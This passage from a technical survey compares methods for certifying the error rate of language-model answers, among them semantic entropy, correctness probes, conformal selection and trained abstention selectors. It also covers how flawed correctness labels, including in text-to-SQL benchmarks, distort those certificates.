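| Ministral 8B, TriviaQA | 72% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B, BioASQ | 50% | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| Ministral 8B, MedicalQA | 23% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranks Llama's answers better than the probe does, but it ranks Qwen's worse, probably because Qwen often repeats the same error in every sample. Those errors have zero entropy, so they tie with Qwen's most reliable correct answers.

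The combined score comes from a second logistic regression on the entropy and the probe's estimate. Within the zero-entropy group the entropy term is constant, so only the probe's estimate affects the ranking. Outside that group, the two signals also differ enough that each adds information to the other, with rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 on TriviaQA.

This matters most at strict targets. With Ministral on BioASQ, scores based on entropy alone never brought the error rate down to 15% at a useful level of coverage. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold for a strict target, the test error stayed well above that target. Adding the probe lowered the error rate among the most confident answers and brought the test error much closer to the target. Choosing by AUROC would have led to the wrong choice, because AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.791 when they added the probe to semantic entropy.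 The excess area under the risk–coverage curve, compared with a perfect ranking, improved from 0.132 to 0.114.

Phillips and colleagues don't certify their thresholds, or claim to. They show the BioASQ result only as curves, so the gain in coverage is hard to quantify. Certifying a 5% error rate would also have been very hard with their data. Ministral answered about 75 of the 150 calibration questions correctly, and with δ = 0.05 the system would have to accept at least 59 answers with no errors.

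### When adding the probe hurts

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the correctness probe generally helps. Their figures support this for the signals that take less compute. Adding the correctness probe raised AUROC in 10 of 12 cases for averaged likelihood and in 9 of 12 for the semantic entropy probe. For semantic entropy itself, AUROC rose in only 5 of 12 cases, though the excess area improved in 7.

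The combination beat both the correctness probe and semantic entropy whenever the probe was at least as good as semantic entropy. But it did worse than semantic entropy alone in seven of the eight cases where semantic entropy was better than the probe. This pattern is consistent with the second regression giving the probe too much weight.

It probably did, because Phillips and colleagues trained both regressions on the same 700 questions. A probe with thousands of activations as inputs can fit 700 answers far better than it will predict new ones. The second regression therefore learned from probe scores that looked more reliable than they were. Phillips and colleagues call this a mild bias, but for Ministral on MedicalQA the combination had an AUROC 0.14 below semantic entropy alone. (Most of the other losses are small enough to be noise, since there were only 150 test questions.)

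The designer can avoid inflated scores without extra labels by splitting the training questions into five parts, scoring each part with a probe trained on the other four, and fitting the second regression to those scores. Phillips and colleagues tried a small neural network in place of the second regression and found no consistent difference, but they trained it on the same inflated scores.

MedicalQA was difficult for every method. The models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly, and adding the probe to semantic entropy widened the gap between the actual and target error rates for three of the four models. For Gemma, the gap matches the value given to a system that answers no questions at any target.

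Combining the two probes takes less compute because it needs no sampling at run time. On TriviaQA, the pair had an average AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.826 for semantic entropy. On BioASQ and MedicalQA, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.04 lower than semantic entropy's.

### Why Kotte's combination certified nothing new

Kotte also combined scores with a logistic regression, but found almost no benefit. The regression took all the scores available for a task and predicted whether the loss would be at or below the target. Kotte fitted it on half of the usual calibration labels and used the other half to choose the threshold. AUROC rose in 23 of 34 combinations of model and dataset, and the average change was 0.004. The worst result was a fall of 0.154 on humanities exam questions, where the regression had only about 120 labels to learn from. (An earlier version of the test, which measured AUROC on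 the questions used for fitting, had shown an average gain of 0.026.)

The combined score never produced a certificate where all the individual scores had failed to. Across four target error rates from 5% to 20%, it produced no certificates with the Hoeffding or Bernstein bounds and two with the betting test. The best individual score produced 7, 8 and 13 respectively on the same data.

Kotte's experiment differs from that of Phillips and colleagues mainly in the scores it combined, which did not include a probe. His agreement scores all came from the same ten samples, so an error repeated in every sample looked safe on every agreement score. His single-score comparison showed that, outside the JSON task, the two token scores were weak and semantic entropy was close to chance. The correlations between his scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.58, much like those between semantic entropy and the probe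 in the Phillips experiment. These correlations don't reveal the weak scores, because a score that is mostly noise also correlates weakly with a good one.

The test also had few cases where a score could produce a new certificate. Most models met the target on the JSON task without using a score, and on the other tasks the models were too inaccurate to meet the targets with almost any score.

None of this explains why the combined score failed to get certificates in some cases where single scores had succeeded. Part of the reason may be that several single scores were tried in each case, but only one combined score. Another likely cause is that Kotte's scan starts at a low minimum group size, which puts finely graded scores at a disadvantage. Combining scores breaks ties, so the first group is often too small to pass even if it contains no errors. A fairer test would have started the scan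 at a larger group size, fixed in advance.

Kotte calls the test conservative because both sides had only half the usual calibration labels. The test is good evidence that recombining agreement and likelihood adds little, but it isn't evidence about whether adding a probe would help. Phillips and colleagues measured ranking without a certificate, so neither study shows how much certified coverage a probe would add to semantic entropy.

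### Certifying a trained predictor

In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) use one pool of labelled questions both to train a predictor of correctness and to certify the answers it selects. They train the predictor on one part of the pool and calibrate on the other. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) follows their default settings and uses a logistic regression with three kinds of input: self-evaluation, uncertainty scores for the question and confidence scores for the answer.

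The calibration works on a batch of new questions. Each new answer j gets a *p-value*, which is small when few wrong calibration answers score as high:

pⱼ = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers scoring at least as high as j) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of calibration questions. With m new questions, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. The system then returns those k answers.

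Suppose there are 199 calibration questions, 100 new ones and a 10% target. Returning 40 answers requires the 40th smallest p-value to be at most 0.04, so at most seven wrong calibration answers may score at least as high as the lowest-ranked answer returned. At a rate of seven in 199, we would expect three or four errors among the 100 new questions to score that high, which is just under 10% of the 40 returned.

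The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and batches, and a batch with no answers counts as having no errors. This convention makes the guarantee valid for every score. With a random score, an occasional batch may have a high error rate, but the many empty batches lower the average.

Gui and colleagues also show that when the calibration set and the batch are both large, power for a given model depends only on how well the predictor separates right answers from wrong ones. An extra input therefore helps only if it improves that separation, which is consistent with Kotte's result. The share of questions answered also depends on how often the model is right.

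(Conformal Alignment's low power in the COIN experiments says little about trained predictors. With one input there is nothing to combine, so the training labels were mostly wasted. COIN's power measure also penalizes any method that controls error only on average, because such a method exceeds its target in many individual trials.)

### A broader mix of evidence

Search results and software tests can supply information that the model's own output lacks. Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, describe UniCR, which feeds likelihood, agreement between samples, support from retrieved documents and the results of running code into one small predictor. They report that at a 5% error rate, leaving out agreement lowered coverage by 2 to 4 points, and leaving out the code results lowered it by 3 to 5 points on programming tasks.

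These figures deserve little weight. Oehri and colleagues don't name the models they tested, and they give most results only as ranges. On programming tasks, unit tests appear both as an input to the predictor and as the definition of a right answer. If these were the same tests, the predictor's input already showed whether each answer was right, and removing them should have lowered performance by far more than 5 points.

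A more basic problem is that the certificate doesn't bound selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. The paper's formula sets the threshold from the scores of wrong answers alone, and as printed it would release 95% of those answers at α = 5%. Reversing the quantile, which is probably what was meant, would release 5% of them, but selective risk could still exceed 5%. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the system releases 15 of those along with 100 right ones, its selective risk is 13%.

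### Training a selector or training the model

A larger trained component can judge the question and the proposed answer together. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen3-14B. The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each, and a program marked the 8,000 answers by exact matching. The researchers then fine-tuned a LoRA adapter to predict those marks.

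The baseline was ordinary self-evaluation by the same model. Terven and colleagues converted both scores to probabilities using 500 more questions and released an answer if its probability of being right exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%. The table gives coverage, then the error rate among the released answers, on 2,000 TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries.

| Test questions and required probability | Self-evaluation | Trained selector |
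|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 65% | 40%, 23% wrong | 41%, 16% wrong |
| TriviaQA, 85% | 0.1%, none wrong | 21%, 11% wrong |
| NQ-Open, 65% | 21%, 63% wrong | 15%, 46% wrong |
| NQ-Open, 85% | 0.2%, all wrong | 4%, 34% wrong |

The first row is the fairest comparison because coverage was nearly equal, and there the selector cut the error rate from 23% to 16%. The second row shows a larger difference because self-evaluation's converted probabilities almost never exceeded 85%, so it released only two answers. A threshold chosen by rank, as in a certificate, might have released more.

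AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Terven and colleagues also used the 8,000 labels to rescale the self-evaluation score, to check that the gain didn't come just from having more labels. As expected, this did not raise AUROC, because rescaling leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

None of these thresholds is certified. As a rough guide, the selector released about 418 answers at 85%, with 47 errors. The Clopper–Pearson bound for those counts is about 14%, so a similar result on a calibration set would pass at a 15% target but not at 10%.

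Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself to say "IDK" when unsure. A right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ, and an abstention 0, where τ is the required probability of being correct. The results varied too much between random seeds to show that any of their changes to this training helped. Twelve of these runs took about 24 hours, while training three selectors took about two hours.

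They point to one weakness of the reward. Training compares each response with others to the same question. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, a higher τ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the model learns nothing about the penalty for an error from the comparison. Other training methods may work better. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* builds selective prediction into fine-tuning and reports better abstention than standard baselines on TriviaQA and two multiple-choice or medical datasets.

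### New questions and new models

The NQ-Open rows show what can go wrong when the questions change. The selector still ranked answers better than self-evaluation did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But Terven and colleagues kept the conversion to probabilities that they had fitted on TriviaQA. Answers that supposedly had at least an 85% chance of being right were wrong a third of the time, and under the study's scoring rule the system would have done better to abstain on everything. (Exact matching rejects some valid answers, but correcting the ones they reviewed didn't make the score positive.)

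So the ranking partly carried over to the new questions, but the threshold did not. New calibration labels would fix the threshold without the need to retrain the selector. Coverage might still be low, since even the top-ranked 4% of answers had a 34% error rate.

Changing the model hurts a probe more, because its weights apply to particular positions in the list of activations, and those positions mean different things in different models. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained monitors on five models and tested them on a sixth, repeating this so that each of the six was the test model once. The monitors had to spot unsupported words in summaries, answers and descriptions based on a given text. A probe on the activations had an average AUROC of 0.51, barely above chance, while token probability had 0.60.

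Their own monitor, LEMON, had an AUROC of 0.69. It reads the model's *attention weights*, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Each layer has many *attention heads* that compute these weights in parallel, and the heads are numbered arbitrarily. In one example, the values at matching positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.04. LEMON's output therefore doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. LEMON also largely ignores a layer's absolute position, so models of different depths can share one monitor. A version without these constraints had an AUROC of 0.59.

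Bar-Shalom and colleagues then used the monitor to stop a response once an error became likely and return only the text before that point. They did not certify an error rate. The area under the risk–coverage curve, where coverage is the share of the text returned, was 8.9 with LEMON and 12.3 with token probability after multiplying by 100 (lower is better). On two other datasets of open questions, the average AUROC across ten combinations of dataset and model was 0.68 for LEMON and 0.54 for token probability.

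An AUROC of 0.69 is low for a strict error target. A transferable monitor also saves only the training labels, because certifying the error rate still requires labeled answers from the new model. It would be most useful where there are enough labels to calibrate a score but not to train one as well.

### Dividing the labels

Using labels to train a score leaves fewer for calibration, so the threshold must pass with a lower observed error rate. Suppose a designer has 1,000 labels and a score that accepts 30% of questions, with a 10% target error rate and δ = 0.05. If all the labels go to calibration, the threshold passes with up to 21 errors among 300 accepted answers, or 7.0%. If half go to training, it passes with up to 8 errors among 150, or 5.3%. To certify the same coverage, the trained score therefore has to cut the observed error rate by about a quarter. With 10,000 labels, the two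 limits are about 9.1% and 8.7%, so a much smaller reduction is enough.

Published experiments divide their labelled questions differently. Gui, Jin and Ren used 20% to tune the inputs, 50% to train the predictor and 30% to calibrate. The 2025 study of online selection used 400 questions for training and 400 for calibration. With a few hundred labels, a designer is probably better off with an untrained score, or a regression with two or three inputs, than with a probe that has thousands of inputs.

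Training labels can also be of lower quality than calibration labels. The certificate stays valid even if the training questions come from another domain or a crude program marked the answers, although the score may be worse. Only the calibration set needs accurate labels and questions from the same source as future questions. A designer can therefore train on an existing public dataset and save the expensive labels for calibration.

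Some calibration labels can also be reused to retrain the predictor. In *ACS*, Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025) rank the calibration answers and a batch of new answers together, then remove them one at a time from the bottom. Each time the procedure removes a calibration answer, it reveals that answer's label, and the designer may retrain the predictor and rank the remaining answers again. The procedure stops when the estimated error rate among the remaining new answers is at or below the target. The guarantee still holds because the retraining never uses the individual labels of the calibration answers still in the ranking.

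This adaptive method can reportedly increase power. Its main limitation for strict targets is that the labels come from the bottom of the ranking, so the predictor learns most about doubtful answers and least about confident mistakes. It also needs a batch of new questions before it can choose which to answer, so it doesn't suit a system that must reply to each question as it arrives.

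## Audits of the correctness labels

The error rates in the earlier sections depend on labels that mark each answer right or wrong. In most experiments a program produced these labels, because thousands of answers are too many to check by hand. The program may compare strings, measure how similar two sentences are, test whether two answers imply each other, have a language model judge the answer, or run code and compare the output. All of these methods mislabel some answers, but a certificate is calculated as if the labels were correct. It therefore bounds how often answers are labelled wrong, which may differ from how often they are wrong.

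String measures can mark even plainly correct answers as wrong. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds one matching word out of six and gives a score of 0.29, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the answer counts as wrong. Two related measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, look for matching sequences of words. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that the standard code returns zero whenever either answer has fewer than two words (ROUGE-2) or four (BLEU), so "Canberra" scores zero even when the reference answer is also "Canberra". Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have one or two words.

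### Random errors and shared errors

Label mistakes that have nothing to do with the confidence score do limited harm. If each label flips with probability p, and right and wrong answers are equally common, Ielanskyi and colleagues' formula gives

measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p

When 10% of labels are flipped, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 and one of 0.70 falls to 0.66. This narrows the gap, but with enough questions the ranking stays the same.

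Random labeling mistakes tend to make a certificate too strict rather than false, as with the flipped preference labels earlier. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested this with a 30% error target by flipping an automatic checker's verdicts. With 20% of verdicts flipped, the error rate stayed below the target, but coverage fell from 59.8% to 35.0%.

Labeling mistakes that correlate with the confidence score are more serious than those unrelated to it. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such mistakes distort the ranking of signals. If the labels wrongly mark high-scoring answers correct or low-scoring answers incorrect, the measured AUROC is too high, by an amount that differs between signals.

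Their main example is answer length. They compared eight signals under seven labelling methods, using four models that answered in full sentences. Summed likelihood and ROUGE-L both give longer answers lower scores, so they agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. Answer length alone did about as well as real confidence signals under the string and embedding labels, but it came last when a language model labelled the answers. Four people also checked each of 450 answers, and the language-model labels agreed best with their judgments.

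### Choosing the labels that favor a signal

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could improve a signal's apparent performance by choosing the labelling method. They compared 14 signals on question answering, first averaging the results over several language-model judges, then using the labelling method that made each signal look best. The table shows how often some of the signals ranked in the top three.

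| Signal | Average over judges | Most favorable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summed likelihood | 38% | 69% |
| Averaged likelihood | 13% | 44% |
| Least likely token | 13% | 50% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-averaged | 56% | 67% |
| Self-evaluation | 25% | 38% |
| Answer length | 31% | 56% |

Changing the labelling method could improve the measured performance of likelihood scores more than that of other signals. Two papers that use different labelling methods could therefore rank likelihood quite differently, even with the same model outputs.

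One study recommends computing each signal's AUROC separately under several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between signals in this field. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten added little. All the judging in the study cost about $40. Averaging can't remove mistakes that the judges share, such as those caused by a wrong reference answer.

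### A certificate for database queries

Correctness can also be judged by running code, which seems more objective. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examined this test for text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question into a database query. The study used the 508 questions of the Spider-Realistic benchmark and four models fine-tuned for SQL (Kwai-32B, Kwai-14B, Omni-32B and XiYan-32B). Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system groups queries that return the same result, answers with one from the largest group, and uses that group's share of the 50 queries as its confidence.

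The usual label marks the chosen query correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on the benchmark's one supplied database. This test is lenient because queries with different meanings can return the same table on a particular database. Liu and colleagues made small changes to reference queries and kept 832 altered queries whose results differed from the originals' on at least one of a larger set of databases. On the supplied database, 7% of these still matched the original.

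The stricter test uses that larger set, a *test suite* with 24 to 59 extra databases for each database design. Two queries pass only if they agree on all of them. The grouping and the labels can each use either test.

Liu and colleagues set thresholds with conformal risk control, using a target of 10% for the average answered-and-wrong rate. They calibrated on half of the questions and tested on the other half, over 200 random splits. When the supplied database was used for both grouping and labels, the rate on test questions was just under 10% for all four models. Under the suite's labels, the same systems had rates of 20.0% (Kwai-32B), 18.1% (Kwai-14B), 19.0% (Omni-32B) and 13.0% (XiYan-32B).

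They then repeated the test with five other scores, using the same answers and certificate. The table shows how many percentage points the suite's labels added to the answered-and-wrong rate.

| Score | Kwai-32B | Kwai-14B | Omni-32B | XiYan-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 10.2 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Mean pairwise agreement | 10.1 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
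| Number of groups | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Averaged likelihood, mean over samples | 8.4 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| Averaged likelihood, highest sample | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 3.0 |

No score came close to removing the gap. Between 3% and 11% of each model's answers passed on the supplied database but failed the suite, and the systems released 61% to 95% of these answers. The gaps were slightly smaller for likelihood, perhaps only because it released fewer answers overall. Liu and colleagues don't report coverage for each score, only a range of 72% to 98% across scores, models and ways of splitting the data.

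They do report coverage for self-consistency with queries grouped by the supplied database or by the suite, using the suite's labels and no safety margin. At a 5% limit on the answered-and-wrong rate, grouping by the supplied database left no model with a usable threshold, while grouping by the suite let three of the models answer 56% to 63% of questions. Grouping by the suite is stricter and separates queries that only looked the same, which breaks up large ties at the top of the ranking. At a 10% limit, the difference in coverage shrank to between 0.4 and 8.9 points. The suite supplied both the groups and the labels, so the gain may be overstated.

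### What two experts found

The suite's labels aren't reliable either, because some reference queries are wrong. One looks for a student called "timmothy" in a database that spells the name "Timmothy", so it finds nothing, and a model that returns the right phone number is marked wrong. Another sorts fuel economy alphabetically and returns Citroen instead of Mazda as the most economical car. Liu and colleagues estimate from an audit by two SQL experts that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query, with an interval of 12% to 23%.

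Two other experts then judged 1,028 distinct answers from XiYan-32B and Kwai-32B. They had to run each query, and they did not see the reference query, any scores or any automatic labels. They agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong 97.9% of the time. The table gives the answered-and-wrong rate of the usual system, with its 10% target, under each set of labels.

| Labels | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
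|---|---|---|
| Supplied database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The suite's labels overstate XiYan-32B's accuracy and understate Kwai-32B's. The experts judged that 15% to 18% of the answers that passed the suite were wrong, and that only about 37% of those that failed it were wrong.

The other reported figures imply that these systems answered roughly 97% and 91% of the questions, so their selective risk by expert judgement was about 21% and 19%. Where the experts agreed, they marked about 20% of each model's answers wrong, so the certified threshold filtered out almost none of XiYan-32B's errors.

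Using the suite for both grouping and labels lowered the expert-judged rate by about 2.4 points for XiYan-32B and 4.6 for Kwai-32B. Coverage for Kwai-32B also fell by about 17 points, and declining that many questions at random would have lowered the rate by about 3 points anyway.

### Scores that share errors with their labels

The choice of database test also affects how well a score appears to perform. The table gives the AUROC of self-consistency for each combination of grouping and labels.

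| Model | Supplied groups, supplied labels | Supplied groups, suite labels | Suite groups, supplied labels | Suite groups, suite labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 0.846 | 0.743 | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Kwai-14B | 0.838 | 0.754 | 0.810 | 0.828 |
| Omni-32B | 0.834 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.850 |
| XiYan-32B | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.706 | 0.744 |

For every model, self-consistency does better under the labels from the test that built its groups. The same is true of the other three agreement scores, which makes 16 out of 16 combinations. The two likelihood scores, which don't use the groups, never show this reversal. (The 16 results aren't independent, since all four agreement scores use the same groups.)

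This pattern may arise because stricter groups really do predict correctness better. Liu and colleagues tested this with the expert labels. Under the suite's labels, building the groups from the suite raised self-consistency's AUROC by 9.2 points for Kwai-32B and 8.3 for XiYan-32B. Under the expert labels, Kwai-32B kept most of its gain, at 6.96 points with an interval of 2.2 to 11.7. XiYan-32B gained only 1.53 points, with an interval of −1.2 to 4.3, which includes zero and excludes the reported 8.3.

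For the usual system with Kwai-32B, the AUROC was 0.63 under the expert labels, 22 points lower than under the labels from the supplied database. With XiYan-32B, it was 0.56 under the expert labels, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Random label mistakes can't explain figures this far apart. For mistakes unrelated to the score, Santilli and colleagues' analysis reduces to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

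where a is the share of passed answers that are really right and b is the share of failed answers that are really wrong. Taking the experts as correct, a is 0.849 and b is 0.363 for the suite's labels on Kwai-32B. Even a perfect score would then have a measured AUROC of only about 0.61, but self-consistency with suite groups reached 0.84. The score must be predicting the labels' mistakes as well as the model's.

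Ambiguous questions are one likely cause. If a question has two reasonable readings, the samples split between them, which lowers agreement. The chosen query may also follow a different reading from the reference query and so fail the test even though an expert would accept it. In a separate review by a language model, 37% of the disputed answers came from questions that did not specify the relevant point.

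Liu and colleagues built the groups from half of the suite's databases and took the labels from the other half, and the AUROC fell by at most 1.3 points. Holding back databases this way doesn't solve the problem, because both halves use the same reference queries and so share the same faults.

The study covers one benchmark and four models, all derived from the Qwen family. The experts judged two of the models on one set of samples. The exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to other tasks.

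### Which earlier results are exposed

The conclusion that agreement scores beat likelihood is the one most at risk, and the SQL results give a rough idea of how much. When the groups and labels both came from the supplied database, self-consistency beat averaged likelihood by 13.5 points of AUROC for Kwai-32B, 9.8 for Kwai-14B and 18.3 for Omni-32B. With the same groups but the suite's labels, the leads fell by roughly a quarter to a half, to 6.1, 7.3 and 12.5 points. For XiYan-32B, likelihood was ahead under both sets of labels. Liu and colleagues don't report the AUROC of likelihood under the expert labels, so the true size of the lead remains unknown.

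On Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' scheduling puzzles, the expected match count's coverage was 28 points higher than likelihood's. This figure is the most vulnerable to labeling errors because the same model compared the samples and graded the answers. If the model misses that two differently worded answers agree, the agreement score falls and the grade may be wrong too.

The same concern applies to the LM-Polygraph benchmark, which used AlignScore to grade outputs. The evidence on AlignScore is mixed. Santilli and colleagues found it among the labelling methods closest to human judgement, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked the confidence signals differently from all the other methods they tried.

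Kotte labelled factual answers by exact match and also measured self-consistency by matching answers to each other. If a model knows a fact but varies its wording, its answers could be marked wrong and its self-consistency score could also be low. On the two factual datasets, self-consistency's AUROC was 0.20 and 0.22 higher than that of the better token score. On multiple-choice exams, where wording can't matter, it was 0.11 and 0.13 higher. Wording errors can't explain the lead on exams, but they may explain some of the larger lead on the factual datasets, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

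In COIN, Wang and colleagues labelled open answers by sentence similarity, and in some runs by entailment. A shared error would tend to raise semantic entropy and the graph scores together, so comparisons among agreement scores are probably safer.

Training can fit a score directly to mistakes in the labels. Phillips and colleagues' probe and Terven and colleagues' selector were each trained and tested on labels from a single method. Both scores could learn which answers the labelling method tends to mark correct, so part of their advantage over untrained signals may not reflect correctness.

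Labeling mistakes can also make strict error targets impossible to certify. If 3% of a model's most confident answers are wrong and the labels mark 4% of the correct ones as wrong, the apparent error rate is 6.9%, which is too high to certify a 5% target with any amount of calibration data. Some of the unanimous "errors" that blocked strict targets in earlier experiments may have been correct answers in an unexpected form.

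Mohri and Hashimoto checked every claim by hand, so labeling errors are less likely to affect their comparison of claims. Multiple-choice scoring doesn't depend on how an answer is worded, though the answer key can still be wrong.

### Certifying with imperfect labels

A designer can allow for label mistakes if their rate is known. Suppose a labelling method marks a share ε of all the model's answers as correct when they are wrong, and the system releases a share c of the model's answers. In the worst case, all of those mislabelled answers are released, so the true selective risk can exceed the risk measured with the labels by up to ε/c. If ε is 2% and c is 30%, the difference can reach 6.7 percentage points, which is more than the total error allowed by a 5% target.

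*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a less pessimistic test that combines many labels from a language-model judge with an estimate of how often the judge errs. The test limits the chance of a false certificate and can detect a safe model more often than a test that uses human labels alone, though the need to estimate the judge's error rates reduces that advantage. For selective answering, the designer should estimate those rates on the answers the system would release, because shared errors can make them differ from the overall rates.

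The judge can also abstain on unclear cases and leave them for people to review. Badshah and colleagues designed their judge this way but didn't carry out the human review.

A certificate for selective risk counts only answers above the thresholds it tests, so nobody has to check answers to the declined questions by hand. In the earlier worked example, the scan stopped after 400 of the 1,000 calibration questions, and the other 600 would not need checking.
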